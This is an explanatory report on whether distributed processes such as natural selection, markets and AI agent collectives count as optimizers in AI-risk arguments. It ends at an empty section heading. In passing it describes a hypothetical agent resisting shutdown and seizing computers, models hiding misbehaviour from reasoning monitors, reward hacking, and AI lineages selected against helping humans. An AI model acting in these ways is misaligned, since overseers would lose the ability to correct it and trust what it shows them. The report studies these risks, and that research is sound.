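# Whether distributed superhuman processes count as optimizers in arguments about AI risk

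## Background: optimizers, natural selection and processes that nobody directs

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence concern optimizers. An *optimizer* is a system that reliably pushes the world toward states that rank high on some measure, and people worry that a powerful one would keep pushing when they wanted it to stop. The usual example is a single machine with a goal, but natural selection also produces results that look aimed at something. It produced the vertebrate eye, with a lens that focuses, an iris that adjusts to the light and a retina that turns light into nerve signals. No human engineer could have designed such an organ from nothing. It evolved without a designer, because animals whose eyes worked slightly better left slightly more offspring for hundreds of millions of years.

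Whether the arguments about AI apply to natural selection matters outside biology, because markets also produce results that nobody planned, and large groups of AI programs working together may do so too. In this report, a *threat argument* is one that reasons from a system's properties to a way it could do great harm. Such an argument might hold only for a machine with a plan, or it might also hold for a process without one. Biologists have already done much to distinguish these cases, since they have disputed for about a century whether natural selection maximizes anything.

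### What it means to maximize something

The most exact description of an optimizer comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. An *expected-utility maximizer* assigns every possible outcome a number, its utility, which measures how strongly the maximizer prefers that outcome. For each available act, it multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that the act will lead to that outcome, then adds up the products. It chooses the act with the highest sum.

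The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 to the walker in any weather, since the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and the walker gets wet, and 10 if the walker stays dry with free hands. The expected value of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker takes the umbrella.

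If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference stays the same, with free hands at the top and a soaking at the bottom. But leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. The choice therefore depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Anyone who claims that a system maximizes expected utility has to name a quantity, the *maximand*, that comes in definite amounts, and those amounts must stay the same from one choice to the next.

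The theory puts few limits on what a chooser maximizes. A preference for giving money to charity over spending it on dinners counts like any other. The chooser doesn't have to do the arithmetic, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people use the theory only to predict choices, without supposing that it describes the mental steps behind them. On that reading, the chooser merely behaves *as if* it maximized something. Only on that reading can we ask whether natural selection maximizes anything, because natural selection has no beliefs.

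### Processes with no one in charge

A *distributed process* is one whose results come from many interacting parts, none of which chooses the overall outcome. In natural selection the parts are organisms, and no organism decides what its species will look like in a million years. In a market the parts are buyers and sellers. A baker sets the price of her own bread, but nobody decides how much bread the whole city eats. A large team of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by taking one action after another) can work the same way, with each agent finishing its own piece of work and passing it on while no agent decides what the whole team produces. A team in which one program hands out all the tasks and can overrule every result is closer to a single planner.

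Such a process is superhuman in the sense that it produces things no single person could design. The eye meets that standard, and so, arguably, does the supply chain behind a pencil. Writers on AI often set a much higher standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, says that an artificial superintelligence must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually every task that people care about. For example, it should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Natural selection would fail that test because it is slow and good at only a narrow range of things.

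A team of AI agents might pass it. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI systems as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They say the result could be a huge collective of nearly identical agents that share what they learn and cooperate closely, or a shifting population of specialists and generalists that organize themselves through competition, much as firms do. The first would look a lot like one agent, and the second like an economy. Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear what societies of such systems would look like.

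### The biology

Genes come in variants called *alleles*. Humans, like most animals, carry two copies of nearly every gene, one from each parent, and the pair makes up the *genotype* for that gene. The *phenotype* is what the organism is like in body and behaviour. An organism's *fitness* is its reproductive success, roughly the number of offspring it leaves, and *mean fitness* is the average fitness across a population. Under selection, types with higher fitness leave more descendants and make up a larger share of the next generation.

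A small example shows how this changes the average. Suppose that offspring are the same type as their parent, and that three quarters of the population belong to a type that leaves two offspring each, while the rest belong to one that leaves four. Mean fitness is 2.5. One generation later, the more fertile type makes up 40 per cent of the population. If both types still leave as many offspring as before, mean fitness has risen to 2.8.

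That condition often fails. Under *frequency dependence*, a type's success depends on how common it and the other types are. *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner 2017) describes a population in which selfish individuals out-reproduce their selfless neighbours, but everyone does worse as selfishness spreads. For illustration, suppose the type with four offspring is the selfish one, and that by the time it reaches 40 per cent of the population, every individual leaves 0.6 fewer offspring than before. Selfless individuals now leave 1.4 offspring and selfish ones 3.4, so selfishness keeps spreading even though mean fitness has fallen from 2.5 to 2.2.

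An *equilibrium* is a state that a process stays in unless something disturbs it. Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. Where malaria is common, one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects its carrier against malaria, while two copies cause the anaemia. When the allele is very rare, nearly all carriers have one copy and benefit, so it spreads. When it is common, many children inherit two copies, so it declines. It settles at a low frequency and stays there, even though in every generation some people have the disease and many others have no protection.

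### A century of dispute

In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate at which fitness increases with the amount of genetic variation in fitness. He compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Many readers took the theorem to imply that average fitness always rises. Two years later the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the adaptive landscape, a picture in which height represents fitness and selection moves a population up the nearest peak. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, Wright used this picture partly because his mentor feared that biologists would not follow the mathematics. Wright was more concerned with how a species on a low peak could reach a higher one than with how it climbed the first.

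The picture of selection moving a population uphill in mean fitness is correct for a single gene, provided that individuals mate at random, that genotypes differ only in their chances of survival, and that those chances do not depend on how common each genotype is. It does not hold in general for two genes. *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973) summarizes three results that the mathematician Patrick Moran proved about the standard two-gene model in 1964: mean fitness does not depend on allele frequencies alone, the population's resting points do not in general coincide with peaks or other level points of mean fitness, and mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next. This happens because sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes, so an allele that helped a parent can harm a child who inherits it alongside different genes. In another early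 model, from 1967, fitness depended on how common each genotype was, and a population could settle stably at a point where fitness is at a minimum.

The counterexamples seemed to refute Fisher's theorem until Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that nearly everyone had misread it. On Price's reading, the theorem covers only the part of the change in mean fitness that Fisher ascribed to selection, so it can be true even when mean fitness falls. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen later took a different approach in his Formal Darwinism project, which aims to prove a mathematical link between changes in gene frequency and organisms that adopt the best strategy available to them.

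The philosopher Jonathan Birch assessed both developments in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2016). He accepted the mathematics of both but denied that either yields a biologically significant maximization principle. He concluded that it may be a mistake to look for a universal principle that theory alone could justify. He thought it more promising to find principles that hold under stated conditions, and then to show that those conditions held while a particular trait was evolving.

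Gardner, however, holds that the total change in mean fitness, which the critics care about, is not very interesting because it does not show where evolution is heading. In the selfishness case, a selfless population would be fitter on average, but evolution moves away from it, as one would predict by assuming that each individual strives for its own fitness. Grafen, in *The left hand side of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, defends the quantity in Fisher's theorem as expressing a simple, robust intuition that Fisher explained badly. The dispute has also reached AI. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a lineage of AI systems that design their own successors, and finds that further assumptions are needed to guarantee that their fitness increases over time.

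### Two fields with opposite habits

The disagreement is roughly between two branches of biology. Ecologists who study behaviour and life histories mostly take maximization for granted. They work out what an animal would do if it maximized its fitness within its constraints, then check whether it does that. Population geneticists, who study how allele frequencies change, mostly deny that this assumption has a general justification. One of them, A. W. F. Edwards, called hill-climbing metaphors "too crude" for the complexities of inheritance.

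Birch points out that if the geneticists are right, ecologists have built whole research programmes on assumptions that are at best unjustified. But geneticists who drop all talk of maximization find it harder to explain why evolution so regularly produces well-adapted organisms.

Ecologists have a practical reason for this habit. For most traits in most species, nobody knows the genetic details, so researchers bet that they can understand the trait without them. Grafen named this bet the "phenotypic gambit". In *Fitness maximization*, Birch accepts it as a way to generate hypotheses worth testing, but objects to treating it as established theory. Gardner similarly defends the practice as a research method rather than a hypothesis about the world, but he also thinks that Fisher's theorem gives it a formal foundation, which Birch denies.

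Some of the dispute comes from conflating different claims. Paternotte (2020) distinguishes whether natural selection tends to maximize something from whether it produces individuals who act as if they maximized something. A process could do one without doing the other.

### Four claims about maximization

Birch also distinguishes between where a process comes to rest and the direction it moves before then. Combining the two distinctions gives four claims.

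| | At equilibrium | During change |
|---|---|---|
| **Population** | **MAX-A:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum, so that any change in allele frequencies would lower it | **MAX-B:** away from equilibrium, selection reliably changes allele frequencies in ways that raise mean fitness |
| **Individual** | **MAX-C:** a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype that maximizes its own fitness among the feasible options | **MAX-D:** away from equilibrium, selection reliably drives the population toward the state that MAX-C describes |

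In the lower row, "fitness" often means *inclusive fitness*, an organism's reproductive success plus its effects on that of its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. A bee that dies defending her sisters may have high inclusive fitness even if she leaves few or no offspring.

The four claims can be stated without genes, for any distributed process, by picking one quantity that belongs to the whole and another that belongs to each part. For a market, these might be the total gain from trade and the profit of each firm. For a team of AI agents, they might be the number of problems the team solves and the score each agent earns. Under MAX-A, the process settles at exactly those states where the quantity for the whole is at a peak. Under MAX-B, the process raises that quantity whenever it has not settled. Under MAX-C, the process is settled exactly when each firm or agent is doing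 as well for itself as its options allow, given what the others do. Under MAX-D, the process also heads toward such a state from wherever it is.

Birch argues that none of the claims entails any of the others. A process might climb reliably whenever it moves but still stop partway up a slope, which would fit MAX-B and violate MAX-A. Or every peak might be a resting point although nothing drives the process toward one. The sickle-cell case illustrates the gap between the rows. In the standard model, mean fitness at the equilibrium is as high as any mix of the existing alleles can make it, as MAX-A requires, but many individuals lack the best phenotype, which is protection from malaria without anaemia. Conversely, once everyone is selfish, no individual could do better by changing, yet the population is worse off than a selfless one would be. Similarly, proving that every firm in a market maximizes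 its profit would not show whether the market as a whole maximizes anything.

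## Finding what a threat argument requires of a system

Whether a market as a whole maximizes anything matters for AI risk only if some threat argument depends on it. Judging a distributed process therefore starts with writing out the argument and listing the properties the process must have for the argument to apply. Debates often skip this step. One person says that markets are superhuman optimizers that humanity has lived with for centuries, another replies that markets aren't really optimizers, and neither has said which danger they mean.

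### Four properties

The common threat arguments mostly rely on four properties. A process has *direction* if it pushes some quantity up. It has *steadiness* if it keeps pushing up the same quantity as conditions change. It has *foresight* if it chooses among options by their predicted results. It has *resistance* if it compensates for interference, reaching the same result another way when one route is blocked.

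A system can have some of these properties without the rest. A thermostat keeps a room close to a set temperature in any weather, and runs the heater more if someone opens a window, but it doesn't predict anything. A simple chess program looks many moves ahead but does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. In the population where selfishness spreads, selection has a direction, since it steadily favours the selfish type, but it has no steady effect on mean fitness, which rises or falls depending on how the types affect each other.

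As with maximization, the parts of a process may have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a market does not necessarily plan ahead just because all its firms do.

### Instrumental convergence

According to the best-known threat argument, almost any final goal gives a capable agent reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made the case in 2008 with the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot wins no games while it is off, and it wins more of them with more computing power. If it reasons well about winning, it therefore has reason to resist shutdown and break into other computers, even though nobody programmed it to do either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later named the general idea instrumental convergence. His list of goals that help with nearly any other goal includes survival, resources, better thinking, better technology and keeping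 one's present goals unchanged.

The threat argument requires an agent that favours some outcomes over others. The agent's goals must also be stable, because gathering resources now is useful only if it still wants the same thing later, and it must be able to predict what an off switch would do to its plans. Resistance to being switched off is the argument's conclusion, so it doesn't need to be assumed.

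Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would help with many goals, but points out that agents have several goals at once. Thorstad would find money useful, for example, but still wouldn't rob a bank. Establishing a threat to humanity requires the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower everyone permanently.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that many people cite in support of the argument. In the version that Thorstad sets out, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a fixed reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The power of a state *s* is

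Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward at *s*, and E is the average over the rewards the states might have. The fraction in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose the futures open from state A include a relabelled copy of every future open from state B. Then A has at least as much power as B under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. By a companion theorem, moving toward the region with more possible futures also tends to be the best choice.

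For example, suppose an agent that cares only about its final state can either shut down, which leaves it in one state permanently, or enter a room with three states, any of which it can stay in. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four possible final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the agent stays on in the other 18.

Thorstad has three objections. First, the theorem concerns shutdown, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would take resources from everyone else. Second, the result depends on representing shutdown as a single dead end. If that dead end is replaced with a sealed region of nine harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep, the best of the twelve resting places lies in that region in three quarters of the possible reward orders. Either most agents would go off to count sheep, which makes the danger easy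 to avoid, or the number of states is a poor guide to an agent's preferences. Third, a given agent acts on the rewards it has. We can infer little about its behaviour from the fact that most reshufflings of those rewards would make it avoid shutdown, unless its designers could easily have produced one of those reshufflings by mistake.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, avoids counting goals. If a goal takes time to reach, shutting the agent down before then makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. The agent therefore has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but Clark concedes that nobody can predict what the agent will do without knowing how strong that incentive is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the argument that AI agents will seek power, but thinks it may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by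 power without knowing its goals. He thinks the argument is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

A later result might seem to remove the need for foresight. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the optimal agent with any decision rule that a change of settings can redirect to other outcomes. One such rule takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting, then chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It predicts nothing, yet it chooses B on five of the six settings. The result does not cover a rule that chooses A on every setting. If more of the possible outcomes involve survival than not, a redirectable rule leads to survival on most settings.

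Natural selection might qualify, since a change of environment redirects it. But the result describes how common a behaviour is across possible settings, while the chess robot poses a more specific threat because it would act against an off switch as soon as it learned of one, before anyone had used it. An insect population does not prepare for a poison it has never encountered, even if resistant insects take over once farmers start spraying. Foresight is therefore still a necessary assumption in an argument that a system would act before anyone intervenes.

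### Coherence and the money pump

The instrumental convergence argument assumes an agent with a settled goal. Coherence arguments are meant to explain why a capable system would have one, by showing that people can exploit a system without one.

Suppose a purchasing program prefers supplier A to supplier B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $100 to switch to a supplier it prefers. It starts with a contract from B and $3,000. It pays to switch to A, then to C, then back to B, and now has the contract it started with and $2,700. After ten rounds it has no money left, which is why such a cycle is called a *money pump*. A program that ranks the suppliers in a consistent order stops switching once it reaches the one it ranks highest.

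A consistent ranking is not enough to give an agent a utility function. In the umbrella example, two sets of utilities with the same ranking led to opposite choices. Clark lists four conditions that the agent's preferences must meet. They must be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, which rules out circles like the one above. They must be continuous, meaning roughly that a small enough change in the odds never reverses a clear preference. They must also be independent, so that mixing the same side bet into two gambles doesn't change which the agent prefers. An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility. This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because any behaviour fits some utility function.

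Completeness, the requirement that an agent can compare any two options, is the easiest to give up. An agent that can't compare two options might refuse every swap between them. If its firm preferences also contain no cycles, no series of trades can return it to its starting point at a loss. Clark notes that the philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed making AI systems accept shutdown by deliberately giving them incomplete preferences, so Clark's own argument doesn't apply to them.

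The coherence argument requires preferences that direct each choice and are stable enough to apply from one trade to the next. It also requires a single chooser with something to lose, and some way for losses to correct or remove that chooser. It doesn't require foresight, since the program loses its money whether or not it anticipates the money pump.

Distributed processes often lack such a chooser, and consistent parts do not guarantee a consistent whole. For example, three AI agents might choose the supplier by majority vote. If one ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, each agent is consistent, but the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. A dealer could then drain the group's shared budget just as easily. If the agents kept separate budgets and made no joint choices, the dealer could not exploit them this way. Coherence alone does not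 make a system dangerous, since a coherent system's only goal may be to water tomatoes. The coherence argument matters mainly because it supplies a premise of instrumental convergence, that the system has a steady goal.

### Pushing too hard on a proxy

People who can't measure what they want usually measure something related to it. *Over-optimization of a proxy* happens when strong optimization pressure on that substitute breaks its connection to what they want. In one case Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head.

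The danger can grow as the pressure gets stronger. Suppose a company tests 1,000 programs and keeps the highest scorers. For 990 of them, the test score equals the program's real quality, with ten programs at each level from 1 to 99. The other ten get their scores by cheating, and score 100 with a real quality of 0.

| Programs kept | Cheats among them | Average real quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 49.5 |
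| Top 500 | 10 | 73.5 |
| Top 100 | 10 | 85.5 |
| Top 10 | 10 | 0 |

Tightening the standard improves the result at every step except the last, which leaves only cheats. The first three rows would suggest that the last step should improve the result too.

Nothing in the example looks ahead, so the argument requires only direction and a measure that stays fixed as the pressure builds. Resistance makes the harm harder to stop once people notice it. Penalties for cheating can also become a proxy. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which developers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it.

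Thorstad doubts that such failures would grow into catastrophes, because language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for the right moral reasons. His argument is reasonable for a system that acts on its understanding of instructions, though a model's answer to a question is limited evidence of what it would do under pressure. The argument does not apply to processes that understand nothing, such as markets or selection procedures, which respond only to the measured quantity unless somebody with better judgement steps in.

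### Selected agents with goals of their own

The selecting process in the proxy example rewards the wrong thing, but *inner misalignment* can arise even when the process rewards the right thing. It occurs when a selection or training process favours X but produces agents that pursue something else that correlated with X during that process. The usual evidence from biology is that natural selection favoured reproduction and produced people who use contraception.

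Thorstad gives two examples from machine learning. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but in settings with plenty of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, then cut them down just as quickly in new environments until none were left. In both cases the training reward was sensible, but the training conditions didn't distinguish it from the goal the agent learned.

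Here the four properties are divided between the selecting process and the agents it produces. The process needs direction and enough steadiness to shape the agents, but it needs neither foresight nor resistance. Any foresight belongs to the agents, and an agent that plans well toward the wrong goal is more dangerous than one that just keeps picking up keys. Showing that natural selection has no goal therefore does not answer this argument, which concerns the goals of the organisms. Thorstad objects on other grounds. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as developers train systems on a broader range of situations, and he notes that the standard examples involve very simple agents.

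### Competition without a villain

Some threat arguments don't require any single agent to have a dangerous goal. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of who carries out which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else may be easier than keeping one member away.

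Critch's main story is about what he calls the production web. Companies adopt software that does managers' work, and those that don't fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other and eventually need nothing from human workers. They sell people cheap goods for years, while regulators struggle to follow what they are doing. In the end they use up land, water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't. The story ends the same way in a version where the software replaces engineers before managers, and in another where banks automate to avoid losing the companies' business. Critch attributes this ending to competitive pressure, which acts as a control loop by removing whoever produces more slowly. He declines to call the process an agent because he thinks that would confuse more than it explains.

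*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well only because they needed people to function. On this account, once machines do the work better, decision-makers at every level would feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who refuse would lose out to competitors. People would lose jobs and their say in economic decisions, AI systems would produce most of the culture, and governments that no longer depend on citizens' work could stop listening to them. Pressure in each area would add to pressure in the others, so a state that depends on AI might not protect people from the changes in the economy.

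An early stage of this may involve teams of humans and AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real chatbot use, suggests that such teams could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output poorly reflected their human members' values.

These arguments require that competition favour leaving people out, and that it keep doing so for years. Critch's version also requires resistance, in the form of his control loop. Individual companies may plan carefully, but nobody has to foresee or want the final outcome.

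### Whether selection pressure is enough

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most direct challenge, arguing that competition wouldn't disempower everyone unless the AI systems were also misaligned. People would still own the capital, so they would still receive its income. An owner could let an AI run a business without oversight and keep the profits, so competition gives no obvious reason for ownership to pass to machines. A small elite might end up with nearly all the power, but Davidson doesn't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would give it up, especially with truthful AI advisers to warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

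Critch's story gives this objection some support. He writes that each company's objective could loosely be described as maximizing production, but that their true objectives are opaque products of training and turn out to conflict with human survival. This is inner misalignment in the individual companies, so the production web doesn't show what competition alone would do.

Kulveit disagrees in *Also very rough response*, a comment on Davidson's post. He expects institutions' AI systems to serve the institutions rather than the people nominally in charge. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say in how it is spent. Another commenter replied that kings lost their power through revolutions and beheadings, which looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual one. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice the change and adjust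 their systems. He also doubted more broadly that the leaders of states and AI companies could lose power without misalignment. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that these leaders might fail to coordinate, or might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, questions whether the pressure would be steady. He says that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back. People form views about where AI is heading, organize, and fight over it, so a trend toward disempowerment could stall or reverse before it went very far. His criticism doesn't show that the opposition would win, but anyone making the argument needs a reason to expect the opposition to fail.

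Lo and Zhao's model makes it possible to put numbers on this. Lineages of AI systems, each made up of copies that share the same weights, compete to reproduce. In every training cycle a copy either spends a fraction *c* of its resources on helping humans or spends everything on making more copies. The model doesn't assume that any copy reasons about human welfare. With probability *p*, a shock such as a fault in the shared weights hits a whole lineage at once, and humans restore some of the copies. They choose a helpful copy with probability *s* and a selfish one with probability 1 − *s*. When *s* is above one half and humans offer no other reward, selection favours lineages in which the share of helpful behaviour is

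*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*)/(2*s* − 1).

Here *h* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore it. Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1.

Suppose the chance of a shock is 0.02 and the cost of helping is 0.05. If humans restore only helpful copies and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours helping 40 per cent of the time. If humans choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, the figure falls to about 28 per cent, and it is zero if their accuracy is below about 78 per cent. Even with perfect accuracy, it is zero once the lineage can do about 41 per cent as much restoring as humans can. If humans restore every copy alike, selection never favours helping, even when the help makes humanity richer, because selfish lineages share the benefit.

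Selection without foresight can therefore work against people or partly in their favour, depending on what people reward. Lo and Zhao add that even a positive share of help may be too small for humans to survive. They also argue that judging AI systems accurately burdens those who do it, while others share the benefit. The opposition that Jedlička expects could weaken for the same reason.

So competition arguments require selection pressure that favours leaving people out, lasts for years and overcomes efforts to redirect it. None of this requires the process to look ahead or have an overall goal, so proving that a market isn't an optimizer wouldn't prove it safe. In another of Critch's stories, which requires even less, two countries each set up systems to retaliate automatically against an attack, one system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone, although no quantity was rising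 beforehand. Davidson's objection casts doubt on how likely competition is to disempower everyone when the AI systems themselves are aligned.

The table lists what each argument needs, and says where a property belongs to the parts of a process instead of the whole.

| Argument | Direction | Steadiness | Foresight | Resistance | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Instrumental convergence** | Yes | Yes | Yes, to predict action before any interference | No, this is the conclusion | A goal that outweighs any concern for people |
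| **Coherence** | Yes, in each choice | Yes, across a series of trades | No | No | One chooser with something to lose; leads to danger only through another argument |
| **Over-optimization of a proxy** | Yes | Yes, in the measure | No | No, but it makes the harm harder to stop | A measure that separates from its purpose under pressure |
| **Inner misalignment** | Yes, in the selecting process | Yes, while selection shapes the agents | Only in the agents, for the worst outcomes | Only in the agents, for the worst outcomes | New conditions that separate the agents' goal from the one selection favoured |
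| **Competition without a villain** | Yes, toward leaving people out | Yes, for years | No, though the parts may have it | Yes, in Critch's version | Weak opposition and, according to Davidson, misaligned AI |

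## Choosing a definition of optimizer and a boundary for the system

People who argue about a market or an ecosystem usually ask whether it is an optimizer, and rarely go through such a list of properties. The answer depends on how they define the word and where they draw the system's boundary. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, notes that no formal definition has won acceptance. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, treats precisely defining an AI system's goals and beliefs as an open problem. There are at least six serious proposed definitions of an optimizer, and natural selection meets only some of them.

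### How small a target the process hits

In *Optimization* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky measures a process by how improbable its results are. He ranks every possible outcome from worst to best. If *N* outcomes were possible and *n* of them rank at least as high as the one that happened, the process has exerted log₂(*N*/*n*) bits of optimization. That is 10 bits if 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes ranks at least that high, and about 20 bits if one in a million does.

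For example, a stretch of five DNA letters, each of which can be A, C, G or T, has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences. If selection leaves a population with the fittest sequence, it has exerted 10 bits. If the population gets stuck at the fourth fittest, selection has exerted 8 bits. Both figures assume that every sequence would be equally likely without selection. If mutation alone would produce the fittest sequence a quarter of the time, the same result counts as only 2 bits. The measure therefore needs a baseline as well as a ranking. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which compares several such measures, defines the baseline as what would happen with no action or with some default action.

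Yudkowsky counts natural selection as an optimization process, and prefers that phrase to "optimizer" partly because it covers evolution. He makes an exception when selection runs in a circle, like the preferences that a money pump exploits. If allele A displaces B, B displaces C and C displaces A, he doesn't regard the changes as optimization.

The formula ignores resource use, so a process that tries every option in turn gets the maximum score however long it takes. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately by defining intelligence as efficient optimization, which is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards. The AI researcher Daniel Filan raises two cases that are more awkward for this definition of optimizer. A bottle cap confines water molecules to a tiny part of the space they could otherwise occupy, so it may count as a strong optimizer. The liver may count as an optimizer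 of income, because nobody can earn money without a working one.

### Whether the system returns after a disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a definition that handles both cases. An *optimizing system* tends to move from a broad set of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, to a much smaller set of target states, and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. The capped bottle doesn't qualify either, because a water molecule placed outside it has no tendency to go back in.

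Flint puts the thing that optimizes and the thing it optimizes inside one boundary. For example, a person trying to earn money forms an optimizing system together with the economy. Flint thinks asking whether the liver is the part doing the optimizing makes no more sense than asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. A tree also has no separate part that does the optimizing, yet it often grows a new trunk after being cut down at the base.

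He does grade systems by how cleanly they divide into engine and object, which he calls duality. His other criteria are robustness, meaning the range and size of disturbances a system withstands, and retargetability, meaning how easily a tiny change gives it a new target. For example, altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, whereas making a tree grow leaves of another shape would require altering the genes in all its cells.

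Natural selection on a single gene can meet Flint's definition. Suppose that people with no copy of the sickle-cell allele survive to adulthood 10 per cent less often than people with one copy, and people with two copies 90 per cent less often. In the standard model, the allele's frequency then moves to 10 per cent from any mix that contains both alleles. If migration raised it to 30 per cent, it would drop to about 25 per cent in the next generation and keep falling toward 10. Flint also allows the target to be a loop of states that the system settles into, so a population in which A, B and C keep displacing each other could be an optimizing system under his definition while doing no optimization under Yudkowsky's.

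A drawback of this definition is that many uninteresting physical systems also meet it. Mathematicians call a set of states that a system tends toward an *attractor*, and very simple systems have them. *Defining optimization* accepts that attractors represent optimizers, and uses a narrower class, agents, for the more interesting cases.

### Kosoy's objection and Flint's side

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, argues in a review of the essay that the definition leaves out what matters most about AI. Kosoy first points out that Flint's target set is just an attractor, and that the clause about disturbances is redundant, since a system pushed elsewhere in its basin will still move to the target. Because the definition isn't especially new, its value has to come from its applications.

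Kosoy objects that the definition leaves out learning. Kosoy defines agency as optimization plus learning, which means an agent can steer any world in a class toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without learning, the category of "optimization risks" would have to include pandemics, because bacteria optimize for infection, runaway global warming, because it optimizes for higher temperature, and even a particle accelerator accident that sets off a vacuum collapse. Kosoy argues that these risks need very different solutions.

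In the review, Kosoy also makes narrower objections. Flint's target set only divides states into hits and misses, whereas an agent typically prefers some misses to others. Flint hoped to help with *embedded agency*, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, but Kosoy thinks nearly all the difficulty there lies in defining learning. Flint also describes a class of AI systems that optimize without being agents, but his example is a tree, which isn't an AI. Kosoy agrees that some systems not designed as agents are dangerous, but only because agency can arise in them anyway.

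When a reader asked about a black hole that swallows the middle of a galaxy, Flint agreed that it would count as an optimizing system and said that his definition wasn't yet a good account of agency. He wanted to pick out systems with the potential to reshape the world, including those with no central mind. He suspects that people look for a central mind because they imagine their own minds to be more centralized than they are. He preferred target sets to rankings because some ranking will fit whatever a system does, whereas anyone can test a claimed target by disturbing the system and seeing whether it still moves toward that target.

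Both have a point, and which one matters depends on the danger being considered. The fear that an AI will plan around its off switch requires a definition at least as strict as Kosoy's, but the fear that competition will push people out does not. The likeness to runaway warming doesn't weaken the argument about competition, since warming also feeds on itself without having a goal. Adding learning to the definition might not exclude natural selection, either. Kosoy equates the ability to steer many worlds with what Yudkowsky calls cross-domain optimization, and Yudkowsky credited natural selection with cross-domain optimization in the discussion under *Optimization*.

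### Whether the system searches internally

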